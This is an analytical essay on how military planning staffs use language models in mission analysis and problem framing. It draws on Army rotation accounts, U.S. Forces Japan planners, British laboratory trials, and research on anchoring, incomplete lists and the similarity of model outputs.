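The captains follow Army doctrine in deciding what AI should do. Under that doctrine, the commander frames the problem, defines the end state and accepts risk, while the staff does the supporting work. The captains want AI to help with the supporting work, but they barred it from determining the commander's intent (a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result) and from choosing the decisive operation (the action that directly accomplishes the mission). They consider AI's absence from course-of-action development the most important finding of the rotation.

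Bell explained that absence differently, saying that large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. If models became good at reading terrain, Bell's reason would no longer apply, but the captains' still would, because they think a responsible commander has to make these choices. Breaking Defense's headline, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), is broader than Bell's remarks support, since Bell also called AI extremely helpful for mission analysis.

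Bell's reason also raises doubts about using models for mission analysis, because many implied tasks arise from the terrain. A brigade that must hold a ridge has to get ammunition up to it, and whether this requires engineers depends on the slope and the soil. If a model can't judge terrain well enough to propose a plan, it will probably also miss some of these tasks.

An invented paragraph from a division order shows how much judgement the supposedly clerical step can involve:

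> 2nd Brigade defends the Orrin road junction from 0500 on 3 June and prevents enemy forces from reaching the airfield before 1st Brigade lands there on 5 June. About 4,000 people remain in Orrin. The town's water plant stays in operation.

Copying out the dates, the units and the two tasks in the first sentence is clerical work. The last sentence is harder to classify because it could be a fact (the plant is running), a restriction (don't damage it) or a task (guard it and bring it fuel). A tool that sorts the order under headings has to choose one.

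The order gives the brigade no task concerning the residents, so anything the tool lists about them is an implied task. Here are three reasonable candidates.

| Implied task in the draft | How it treats the residents | What the brigade would prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Move residents out of Orrin | An obstacle to the defense | Trucks, routes and a reception camp |
| Protect and supply residents in their homes | Part of what the brigade is defending | Positions outside the town, food deliveries |
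| Search residents for enemy scouts | A possible threat | Checkpoints and interpreters |

A careful staff might want all three, or might ask the division what it intends. But if the draft lists only the first, an officer who validates it will reasonably ask whether the brigade can move 4,000 people by 3 June, which is the wrong question if the division expects them to stay. If the warning order includes the task, the battalions will be looking for trucks within the hour.

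Assumptions involve even more interpretation. The draft might include "The enemy will attack along the main road", which requires first forming a view of the enemy. It might leave out a more basic assumption, that holding the junction will keep the enemy away from the airfield. The order puts the two tasks in one sentence as if the first accomplished the second. If a forest track bypasses Orrin, the brigade could hold the junction and still lose the airfield. A tool could extract both tasks correctly and still miss this assumption, because no sentence in the order states it.

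### The defense: people check it, and have more time to think

The captains say that people still had to validate the essential tasks, judge the assumptions and assess the risks. They report that the tools got unit designations wrong, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement), invented names for control measures that did not exist in the original order, and gave travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains warn that any of these errors could have led to soldiers firing on their own side or missing a linkup, and they credit the section chiefs with catching them.

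This is good evidence that the section chiefs read the drafts critically. It doesn't show what share of the errors they found, because the captains give no counts and can list only the errors that somebody noticed.

A staff could estimate how many errors remain by having two officers check the same draft separately. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second officer found two thirds of the first officer's errors. If that officer is equally good at finding the others, 10 is about two thirds of the total, so the draft had about 15 errors. Between them the officers found 14, so about one is left. This method works reasonably well for wrong unit names but badly for missing assumptions, because two people reading the same list may easily overlook the same gap, which would make the estimate too low.

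Checking also becomes impractical as the source material grows. An officer can compare a list of tasks with one division order. But Bell said that drone sensors generated more than 25,000 reports in ten days, and that the brigade processed them all with AI. That is about one report every 35 seconds, so nobody could have checked the summaries against all of them. According to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026), Bell put AI on the staff "where we could control it". Control is easier with a single order than with a stream of reports feeding the enemy estimate.

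The captains' other defense is that the tools freed time for people to think, and they put understanding the problem first among the uses of that time. But the uses Bell described come later in the process. The staff spent a little over four hours on average war-gaming, and the battalions had longer to plan and rehearse. Both are valuable, but any mistake in the mission analysis carries over into the war-game, as in the Kell example. Neither account describes anyone using the extra time to go back and question the mission analysis.

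The captains also write that a staff with a structured draft "behaves fundamentally differently" from one facing empty paragraphs. They mean this as praise, and a tired staff probably works better with something to react to, but reacting to a draft is also how a staff becomes anchored on it.

### What people miss in an incomplete list

An officer can check a wrong unit name against the order, but a missing assumption is harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to check. The War College students who left out Taiwan had the same difficulty. *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a National Academies review of behavioral science for the intelligence community, includes the failure to recognize missing information among well-documented errors of judgement.

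Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein measured this failure in 1978 with fault trees, which are diagrams that branch from a malfunction into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. A seventh category was labeled "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start were delayed by each category of problem.

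Other students saw a tree without three of its six branches (starting system, ignition and mischief). Students with the full tree attributed 39 percent of the delays to those three causes and 7.8 percent to "all other problems". The students with the shorter tree should therefore have attributed about 46.8 percent to "all other problems", which now included the missing causes, but they attributed 14 percent.

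| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" if they had allowed for them | "Other" they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The instructions told the students that the tree's major categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. A similar warning at the top of a model's draft may not help much either.

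The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. This is slightly harsh, because mechanics with the shortened tree gave "other" about half of what they should have, while students with the same tree gave it less than a third. Experience apparently helped but still left a large gap. The size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain, because only 16 of them had the shortened tree and 13 had the full one.

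The result held in a second study, where people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. This second finding may worry a commander more, because it suggests that a short list of things that could go wrong makes the whole plan look safer.

### Why the estimates fell short

Slovic and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a cause as likely when examples come to mind easily, and the diagram brought to mind only the causes it showed.

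*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) gives a rival explanation, that people may begin by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. This is a form of anchoring in which the list supplies the starting number. The equal share is about 14 percent with seven categories and 25 percent with four, so removing three categories raises the starting share for "other" by about 11 percentage points, while the correct share rises by much more.

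This can't fully explain the car experiment, though. Someone who started at 25 percent, remembered the missing causes and adjusted too little would still end up above 25 percent, but all three groups averaged less than that. Some people must have forgotten the missing causes or counted them under another branch. A student with no "ignition system" branch might, for example, have put a faulty ignition switch under the battery. That student would have remembered the cause, so the low figure for "other" would exaggerate how much people forgot.

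Fox and Clemen found in five studies that the pull toward equal shares weakened as people knew more about the subject, although top experts in decision analysis were still susceptible. More recently, Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated several related experiments with 603 Americans online. In one type of question, people judge whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week. Some wordings encourage them to think of two possibilities (it will or it won't), and others of seven days. The replication mostly succeeded, but the effects were weaker than in the original, and one of the questions and a test involving actual choices gave no consistent support. Ding and Feldman did not repeat the car experiment.

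### From a car to a list of assumptions

Some of this should apply to staff work. A staff's list of assumptions, like the fault tree, divides a messy subject into neat headings, and the reader has to judge how much lies outside them. The experiment also gives little reason to think expertise alone will solve the problem. Section chiefs who can spot an inverted phase line may still underestimate what an orderly list has left out. They may underestimate it by more than the mechanics did, since a car that won't start is a familiar problem and a brigade may never have seen the Orrin junction.

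But the participants estimated percentages and were not asked to suggest missing branches. Most of the students could surely have named the ignition if asked what else might be wrong. So the experiment suggests that people reading an incomplete list worry too little about what it omits, not that they are unable to complete it. A section chief who has to propose two missing assumptions may do much better than one who has to approve the list.

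There is also no correct answer to compare against, because nobody has a full list of the assumptions behind a division order, and some missing ones don't matter. Fischhoff and colleagues, by contrast, knew which branches were missing from their tree because they had removed them, and could calculate the shortfall from the answers of people who had seen the full tree.

The experiment is about incomplete lists, whether a person or a model writes them. A tired captain also forgets things, and a model that produces thirty assumptions may well cover more than the captain's eight. In that case the staff would be better off with the model's list, even if it trusted the list too much. The captains say that the tool extracted tasks and limits from the order faster and with fewer errors than manual scanning. But they give no figures, and the errors they describe are all wrong entries, not missing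 ones, so the Fort Polk account can't show whether the model's list was more complete than one the staff would have written.

Running the tool more than once would help a little, though it would not reveal an assumption that every run leaves out. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025) found that a planning application gave inconsistent outputs. That is a problem in a finished order but could be useful here. If one run lists evacuating Orrin as a task and the next lists feeding the residents, the staff has found a place where the order needs interpretation.

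### Assessing the brigade's rules

The captains recommend using AI "aggressively" to draft mission analysis, and also at receipt of the mission, in orders production and in red teaming (looking for weaknesses in one's own plan). They would prohibit it from writing the commander's intent, the decisive operation or any product that needs a commander's approval "without explicit human validation". That phrase leaves it somewhat unclear whether a model could draft the intent if a person approved it. Bell was clearer, saying of the intent, "That is my responsibility."

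This ban is a good way to keep the commander accountable, but it does less to keep the commander's thinking independent. Suppose the commander at Orrin receives a briefing built on the draft that treats the residents as an obstacle, and then writes by hand, "Clear the town quickly and hold the junction until 1st Brigade lands." That intent still depends on an implied task the model selected and on an assumption nobody listed. The ban would protect more if, before seeing the draft, the commander finished the separate analysis that doctrine calls for.

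The executive officer's use of AI to ask questions has a similar limit. The captains give two examples of these questions. One asks what the brigade's biggest vulnerability would be while one unit passed through another, and the other asks what would happen to the artillery plan if the main effort breached thirty minutes early. Both are useful questions about carrying out a plan. The brigade could have used the same tool much earlier to ask what must be true for its tasks to achieve the division's purpose. At Orrin, that question leads fairly directly to the forest track.

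It would be better to divide the work within mission analysis between models and people. Models could extract names, deadlines, command relationships and plainly specified tasks, which officers can check against the text. People would make the first list of implied tasks and assumptions, and a model could then add to it. The brigade would lose some of the time it saved, but the captains don't break down the 23 hours, so it is hard to say how much.

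The brigade already had a tool that would limit the extra work. When the plans officer talked through the defense, people supplied the ideas first and the model put them into the required format. A staff could use the tool the same way when it reads the division's order. Two or three officers would spend twenty minutes saying what the division wants, what else the brigade will have to do and what they are assuming. A model would turn the transcript into a list, and the staff would compare it with the automatically extracted one. The officers could still miss the forest track, but they would have looked at the map before reading the extracted list.

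The captains also want a single authoritative version of each product, version control and a named person to validate each type of product. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. These measures would probably help most with correcting wrong names and times, and with stopping an error from passing from one product to the next, as in the Leavenworth example. They could also give some warning of omissions if the brigade kept the model's first draft. If the staff made forty corrections to that draft but added no assumptions, the draft may have been complete, but more likely the staff only proofread it.

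Their final rule is to assume that connectivity will fail and to rehearse planning without the tools, which ran in a connected, unclassified environment at Fort Polk. A brigade could use such a rehearsal to measure how much is missing from its lists. Half the staff would analyze a division order with the tools and half without. An experienced planner from outside the brigade would then judge which assumptions missing from each list would have changed the plan.

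## Planners who used models to widen the frame: U.S. Forces Japan and a British trial

Unlike the brigade at Fort Polk, which wanted a usable draft quickly, planners at U.S. Forces Japan had models produce several competing drafts and studied where each one failed. In an earlier British trial, two former planners discussed a problem and then used a model's suggestions to challenge their own ideas. These cases are the best evidence that a model can make a staff less attached to its first framing of a problem, but both accounts come from participants and neither case had a comparison group.

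### A headquarters that fitted no single frame

*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes campaign planning at U.S. Forces Japan, where Denzel is a Marine Corps planner. Denzel is also a graduate of the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies. The planners used models in their ordinary work to summarize, draft and reframe. They worked mostly on classified networks, where they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven Smart System. They also experimented with Ask Sage, which offers models from several companies, including OpenAI.

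The headquarters' purpose was hard to define. Its work combines military readiness, diplomacy, managing the alliance and carrying out policy, often at once. These responsibilities come from different authorities, and success means something different for each. Denzel argues that doctrine works best when planners can reduce a mission to one dominant purpose and derive everything else from it.

The models kept producing neat frames that grouped the tasks, arranged the objectives and gave a plausible account of the command's purpose. But each frame failed in a different place, usually because it put one role below another. The planners found no frame that covered every role without distorting some of them.

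So the planners recommended accepting three roles, each with its own missions and functions, even though the roles did not form a tidy hierarchy. They did not offer the commander a best fit or a shortlist. According to Denzel, accepting all three let the commander set priorities within each role separately.

### How several drafts became a test

Denzel doesn't quote the frames, understandably for classified work, so this example is invented. A headquarters in an allied country has to keep aircraft ready to fight, settle disputes with the host government about its bases, and carry out agreements signed in Washington. A planner asks a model to define the command's purpose and gets back an answer that the command exists to prepare forces for war, with everything else listed as support.

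If the staff had only this draft, they would probably edit it and keep its frame. Someone would notice that the base disputes are near the bottom and add a line about "host-nation engagement". If the draft had taken two weeks to write, the staff would also have a good reason to stop there. But drafting another frame now takes a few minutes, so the planner asks for one that starts from the alliance and one that starts from policy.

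| Purpose of the command | What the frame handles well | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare forces for war | Exercises, alerts, defense plans | Base disputes wait until an exercise needs the runway |
| Manage the alliance | Talks with the host government | Any alert that annoys the hosts looks like a mistake |
| Carry out Washington's policy | Agreements and reporting | Nobody knows what to do in a crisis before Washington replies |

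The planners check every frame against the same list of responsibilities, taken from the command's orders and agreements. Without that list, they would judge each frame only by its own headings, and every frame would seem complete.

The planners then compare the failures. In the table, each frame handles something well that another neglects, so the model evidently has the information, and the trouble comes from deciding which role ranks first. The planners can ask the commander a specific question: if a surprise alert would upset the host government a week before a base agreement expires, does the alert or the agreement matter more? If all three frames had mishandled the base disputes, the model might have lacked information about them, and the staff could have given it more documents.

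If Strack and Mussweiler's explanation of anchoring is right, a single draft mostly brings to mind reasons to accept it. A second draft from the same facts gives the officer reasons for a different answer, and the officer can't accept both as the command's main purpose. People are also less attached to a page that took three minutes to produce. This account of the planners is an inference, because Denzel did not record what they thought before and after reading the frames. The first frame could still have anchored them if they treated the later ones as variations on it.

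The same method would work quickly at Kell. The bridge frame fails if the enemy blows up the bridge, and the two-crossings frame fails if the engineers can't support a second site, so the staff would know which two facts to check first. But the staff could not copy the solution from Japan, because a brigade with one road and one night has to choose one purpose, whereas a headquarters with years ahead of it can keep three going.

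### How much the models contributed

Officers who worked at U.S. Forces Japan every day presumably already knew that it had several jobs, so the models may mainly have helped them show why a single purpose was not enough. That would still be useful, since a commander may find it easier to reject a tidy statement of purpose after seeing several fail. But a group of experienced planners might have reached the same three roles without the models, and Denzel reports no comparison with such a group.

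The outcome is also slightly at odds with the rest of Denzel's argument. Most of the article urges commanders to decide what matters most, accept that something else will suffer, and stop hiding the choice behind balanced plans. Accepting three roles side by side could be a way to avoid that choice. Denzel answers that the commander can still set priorities within each role. That works as long as the roles don't compete for the same people. If the same twelve officers run the exercises and negotiate over the bases, somebody still has to decide which job comes first.

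### Coherent drafts that replace a decision

Denzel, who described the success, also reports having seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as "an acceptable stand-in for decision". The article doesn't say which staffs or how often, but the observation suggests that access to a model did not by itself make planners compare different ways of framing the problem.

The article also warns that a model will apply doctrine cleanly to a mission that doesn't fit it. Because the output has the expected objectives and lines of effort, the commander and staff may never learn of the mismatch. In the invented headquarters, the model could write that the command "strengthens deterrence through readiness, partnership and policy". This sounds better than any of the three frames in the table, but it omits the conflict between them, so the commander never hears the question about the alert. A staff that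 generated several frames and then asked the model to combine them would probably lose most of the benefit of having several.

More detail doesn't help either, in Denzel's view. A model will add detail whenever a planner asks, and assumptions tend to become harder to change in long, exhaustive plans. Plans can also seem good enough to brief before anyone has decided what comes first.

Denzel wants staffs to show commanders the AI-generated frames with an analysis of where the frames fail, so that others can check whether the staff exercised judgement. This demands more than a slide stating that humans remain responsible. But a model can write the failure analysis, as it can the design products, even if no planner has compared the frames with the command's duties.

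### Sicily, with a model that arrived late

The British trials are older and used much weaker technology, but they show more of the procedure. *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, reports two laboratory evaluations from January and March 2024, part of a project for the British defence laboratory Dstl. The team had generated 65 ideas for improving the planning of major operations and picked eight to develop. Two former planners tried working versions of two of the eight on Operation Husky, the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943.

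The first tool, the Stakeholder Mapper, grew out of a teaching diagram showing how different people see a pig. A child sees a pet, a vet sees a patient, a farmer sees income and an author sees inspiration. The tool was meant to show the different views of a military problem. Planners gave it a "critical issue", such as a possible Allied action, and it returned a picture of who would care about it and why.

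The tool ran on Falcon 40B, an open model that the team hosted locally. It could also use GPT-3.5, but the team did not evaluate that version. The software picked out the names of people and groups, and the model described their interests using a small set of documents about the operation and a transcript of an earlier planning discussion. The planners could open the passages on which each description was based.

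In the January trial, the two planners began by discussing the mission, then asked for a diagram or accepted a prompt suggesting one. Part of the software that passed messages between them and the tool wasn't finished, so researchers did its job over chat. The tool took 10 to 15 minutes to respond, and the planners went back to their discussion while they waited. They could then use as much of the output as they wanted, or finish the mission analysis without it.

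The delay was probably useful. The planners had already said something about who mattered when the model's answer arrived, so they could see what it added. An answer that takes two seconds can arrive before anyone has finished thinking.

According to Turner and colleagues, the tool added stakeholders whom the planners had not considered or did not know about. The planners then discussed how these groups might react to events, the kind of "what if" thinking the tool was meant to encourage. They also spent less time searching documents. In an invented example, two officers focused on the German and Italian armies might forget the Vatican, which had its own reasons to care about bombing in Italy. They could add the Vatican without accepting the model's view of the campaign.

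This is modest, but it addresses a weakness that people are poor at spotting in their own work. In the car experiment, readers of a shortened list worried too little about what it left out. A second list from a different search can supply some of the missing items, but not all of them. The tool relied on the documents it had, so a group that none of them mentioned could easily stay missing, and some of what it drew from the old transcript could be the planners' own earlier ideas.

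The Marine Corps students, by contrast, found a model's answers redundant when they worked in their own field. The explanation in War on the Rocks was that an expert is less likely than a novice to get new insights from a model at the expert's own level. The British planners were experts too, but the Stakeholder Mapper only had to list names drawn from a wide range of text, which did not require more planning expertise than they had.

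### Weak suggestions that still started an argument

In March the same two planners tried a tool that did compete with their expertise. It proposed "decisive conditions", a NATO term for a combination of circumstances or events that gives the commander a marked advantage or helps achieve an objective. The project team preferred to define them more broadly, as fundamental changes in how the whole system behaves. The tool's model was also a closed system, which Turner and colleagues don't name.

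The planners again worked on their own conditions through conversation and used the tool when they wanted it. The tool produced a long list, with a title, a description and source passages for each item, and checked its proposals against guidelines the researchers had drawn from experts.

The planners questioned the quality and relevance of some of this output. They normally derived conditions from the critical vulnerabilities of the operation's "center of gravity", which in this project meant the crux of the whole problem. The tool had too little information about those vulnerabilities, so it worked mostly from the desired end state, and the planners called the results "too deductive". To take an invented example, if the goal is Allied control of Sicily, a tool working backwards might propose "the Allies control Sicily's ports", which is true but gives the planner little to work with. In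 the same example, if the crux were the partnership between Italy and Germany, one vulnerability would be Italian troops' reluctance to keep fighting beside the Germans. Starting there might lead to "the Italian garrison no longer supports the German defense". Some of the tool's proposals were also written at the level of individual battles, apparently because some of the source documents were.

Even so, Turner and colleagues report that most of the suggestions were useful and enough were new. The planners discussed and criticized their own conditions and the reasoning behind them. Although the tool saved them effort elsewhere, they had to spend extra time working out where the weaker suggestions came from.

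The model's weakness may have protected the two planners from anchoring, since they were experienced enough to see that its conditions were poor and had little reason to defer to them. A current model would probably write conditions that read as well as the planners' own, which would make its suggestions more valuable but also easier to adopt without an argument. The 2024 trials can't show how the same two people would have treated a better draft.

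In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, their slides for a September 2024 conference, Turner, Roberts and colleagues (2024) credit the benefit partly to the novelty of the output rather than its accuracy, "when used by expert planners". The paper also suggests that this kind of planning should perhaps hold AI to a lower standard of accuracy than higher-risk work. That is reasonable for an idea two people are about to scrutinize, but less so for a claim about a stakeholder's loyalties that ends up in the enemy estimate, where an error can do as much harm as anywhere else.

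The paper also expresses the hope that people and machines will reuse these shared products in later planning and in other headquarters. That would weaken the protection, because the two planners knew which suggestions they had doubted and why, but the next staff would receive the conditions without the conversation. It would be safest to pass on each condition with the objections the planners raised.

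### What the trials could not measure

The two planners belonged to the research team and had led a week of planning on the same invasion, which produced some of the data that the tools used. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the planners could therefore easily tell good output from bad, but also needed the tools less than a staff facing a new situation would. It is somewhat impressive that a tool could still show them unfamiliar stakeholders after that week. Their experience makes it less surprising that they did not accept a draft uncritically.

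The evidence comes from researchers' observations and their conversations with the two planners afterwards. The planners worked without time pressure, and the researchers sometimes paused the work to clarify what the tools were doing. The stated aim was to develop evidence of benefits. Turner and colleagues present the trial as a first step and want later trials, with unfamiliar scenarios and new participants, to test for harm as well.

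Their claim that planners and tools together did better than either would have alone therefore goes beyond the evidence. Nobody gave the same task to a comparable pair without the tool, or scored the finished products. The planners might have thought of the missing stakeholders after another hour of talking. The narrower finding, that a late suggestion brought up groups they had not mentioned, is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on such a comparison.

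### Why these planners did not defer

Both groups had more than one proposal in front of them. The Army War College team that deferred to Donovan apparently had a single recommendation, so having a plan meant defending it. Planners in Japan who defended one frame had to explain why its weaknesses mattered less than those of the others.

The British planners also had a view before the model produced one, because they had talked first and knew the invasion well. Denzel doesn't say whether the planners in Japan wrote anything down beforehand, but they knew the command's duties from daily experience and could test the drafts against that knowledge.

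Both groups treated the models' output as something to argue with. This is partly a habit, which a staff's leaders can encourage or discourage. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that subordinates may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. A staff could follow that rule either by writing its own frame and asking a model to criticize it or by submitting the model's first draft.

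The British project also tried to prompt debate without supplying an answer, by asking planners questions. In *Assessing novel C2 socio-technical AI enabled planning concepts*, Attfield, Leggatt and colleagues describe a test of "Hey Socrates", a proposed system that would follow a planning discussion and ask about loose ends. The test used no working AI. Researchers listened to the planners during a two-hour task and sent them questions over chat, following written guidelines. A question such as "Who loses if this succeeds?" gives planners less to anchor on than a finished paragraph does, but questions can still steer them. For example, asking how quickly the brigade can reach the bridge assumes that it should go there.

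These cases do not show which difference mattered most. Prior knowledge is a strong candidate, since it would help people notice a bad suggestion regardless of how many they received or when. If prior knowledge did matter most, a staff that knows little about the situation may just choose the best-written of five frames. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some staffs one frame and others five, with half the staffs in each group writing their own frame first.

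### Whether one model can supply real alternatives

Five drafts help only if they contain more than one idea. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that a model often repeats itself and that different models often give strikingly similar answers. In the paper's best-known example, the models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

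Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, looked again, using 50 answers from each of 15 newer models. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers, followed by the sculptor at 18.4 percent and the weaver at 13.6 percent. An answer could contain several comparisons. In the answers from 43 models that Jiang's team shared with them, the river appeared in 90.2 percent.

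If a model uses its most common frame 80 percent of the time, a staff that asks for five separate drafts has about a one in three chance of getting that frame in all five. The wording will vary, so the staff may think it has considered five alternatives.

This also affects what planners can conclude when every frame fails. Denzel took the failures in Japan as a sign that no single explanation fit the mission. Suppose planners start with an even chance that some single frame would work, and that a model would find it once in five attempts. Six independent failures would lower that chance to about 21 percent. If the six drafts all restate one idea, they amount to one attempt, and the chance falls only to about 44 percent. The frames in Japan failed in different places, so they were probably not all the same idea. But they may have shared a less visible premise, such as that the headquarters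 should keep every job it already had.

Rewording the prompt helps somewhat. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, it seems to have made the most common idea less dominant without clearly adding others. They tried instructions such as avoiding clichés, or working out what most models would write and then choosing something else. Across twelve topics, the most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 34 percent. The estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which was not statistically significant.

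Asking for a list may do more. In the time example, 132 answers listed several metaphors instead of choosing one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the lists came from five of the models and the example did not test the effect of asking for lists. But a planner can easily ask for six different problem statements in one request, and the model can then at least avoid repeating what it has just written.

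Metaphors are very different from mission analysis, and there is no human baseline for them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting answers from people online but suspected that most of them had used a language model. "Time is a river" is a very old human idea, and officers who attended the same schools and read the same doctrine may well converge on one frame as often as models do.

Switching between companies' models is easier than it was when Denzel wrote. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Under Secretary Emil Michael had told reporters in September that Maven's work had moved to other models months earlier. He called relying on one model a mistake, because any supplier can fall behind. Having several models should also help a staff that wants rival frames,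 though perhaps not by much, since the river dominated a pool of models from three companies.

Wording is a poor guide to how much a staff's frames differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas often scored as highly similar on the measure Jiang's team had used, because they answered the same request. Two problem statements for the same division order will share most of their nouns even if they frame the problem differently. It is more useful to check whether the frames would lead to different restated missions, and whether some report would support one and count against the other. "Seize the bridge before dawn" and "secure the bridge before the reserve arrives" fail this test. "Get the division across the river" passes when compared with either, because news that the enemy has mined the bridge would count against the first two but not the third.

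The most promising way to get real alternatives may be to vary the documents the model is given. Drafts that all start from the same order can all repeat the same mistake. In the Sarn valley, the staff could give one copy of the model the division's order and another only the complaints about police checkpoints and the records of the insurgents' court. A draft based on those complaints and records would be unlikely to present the district government as a reliable partner.
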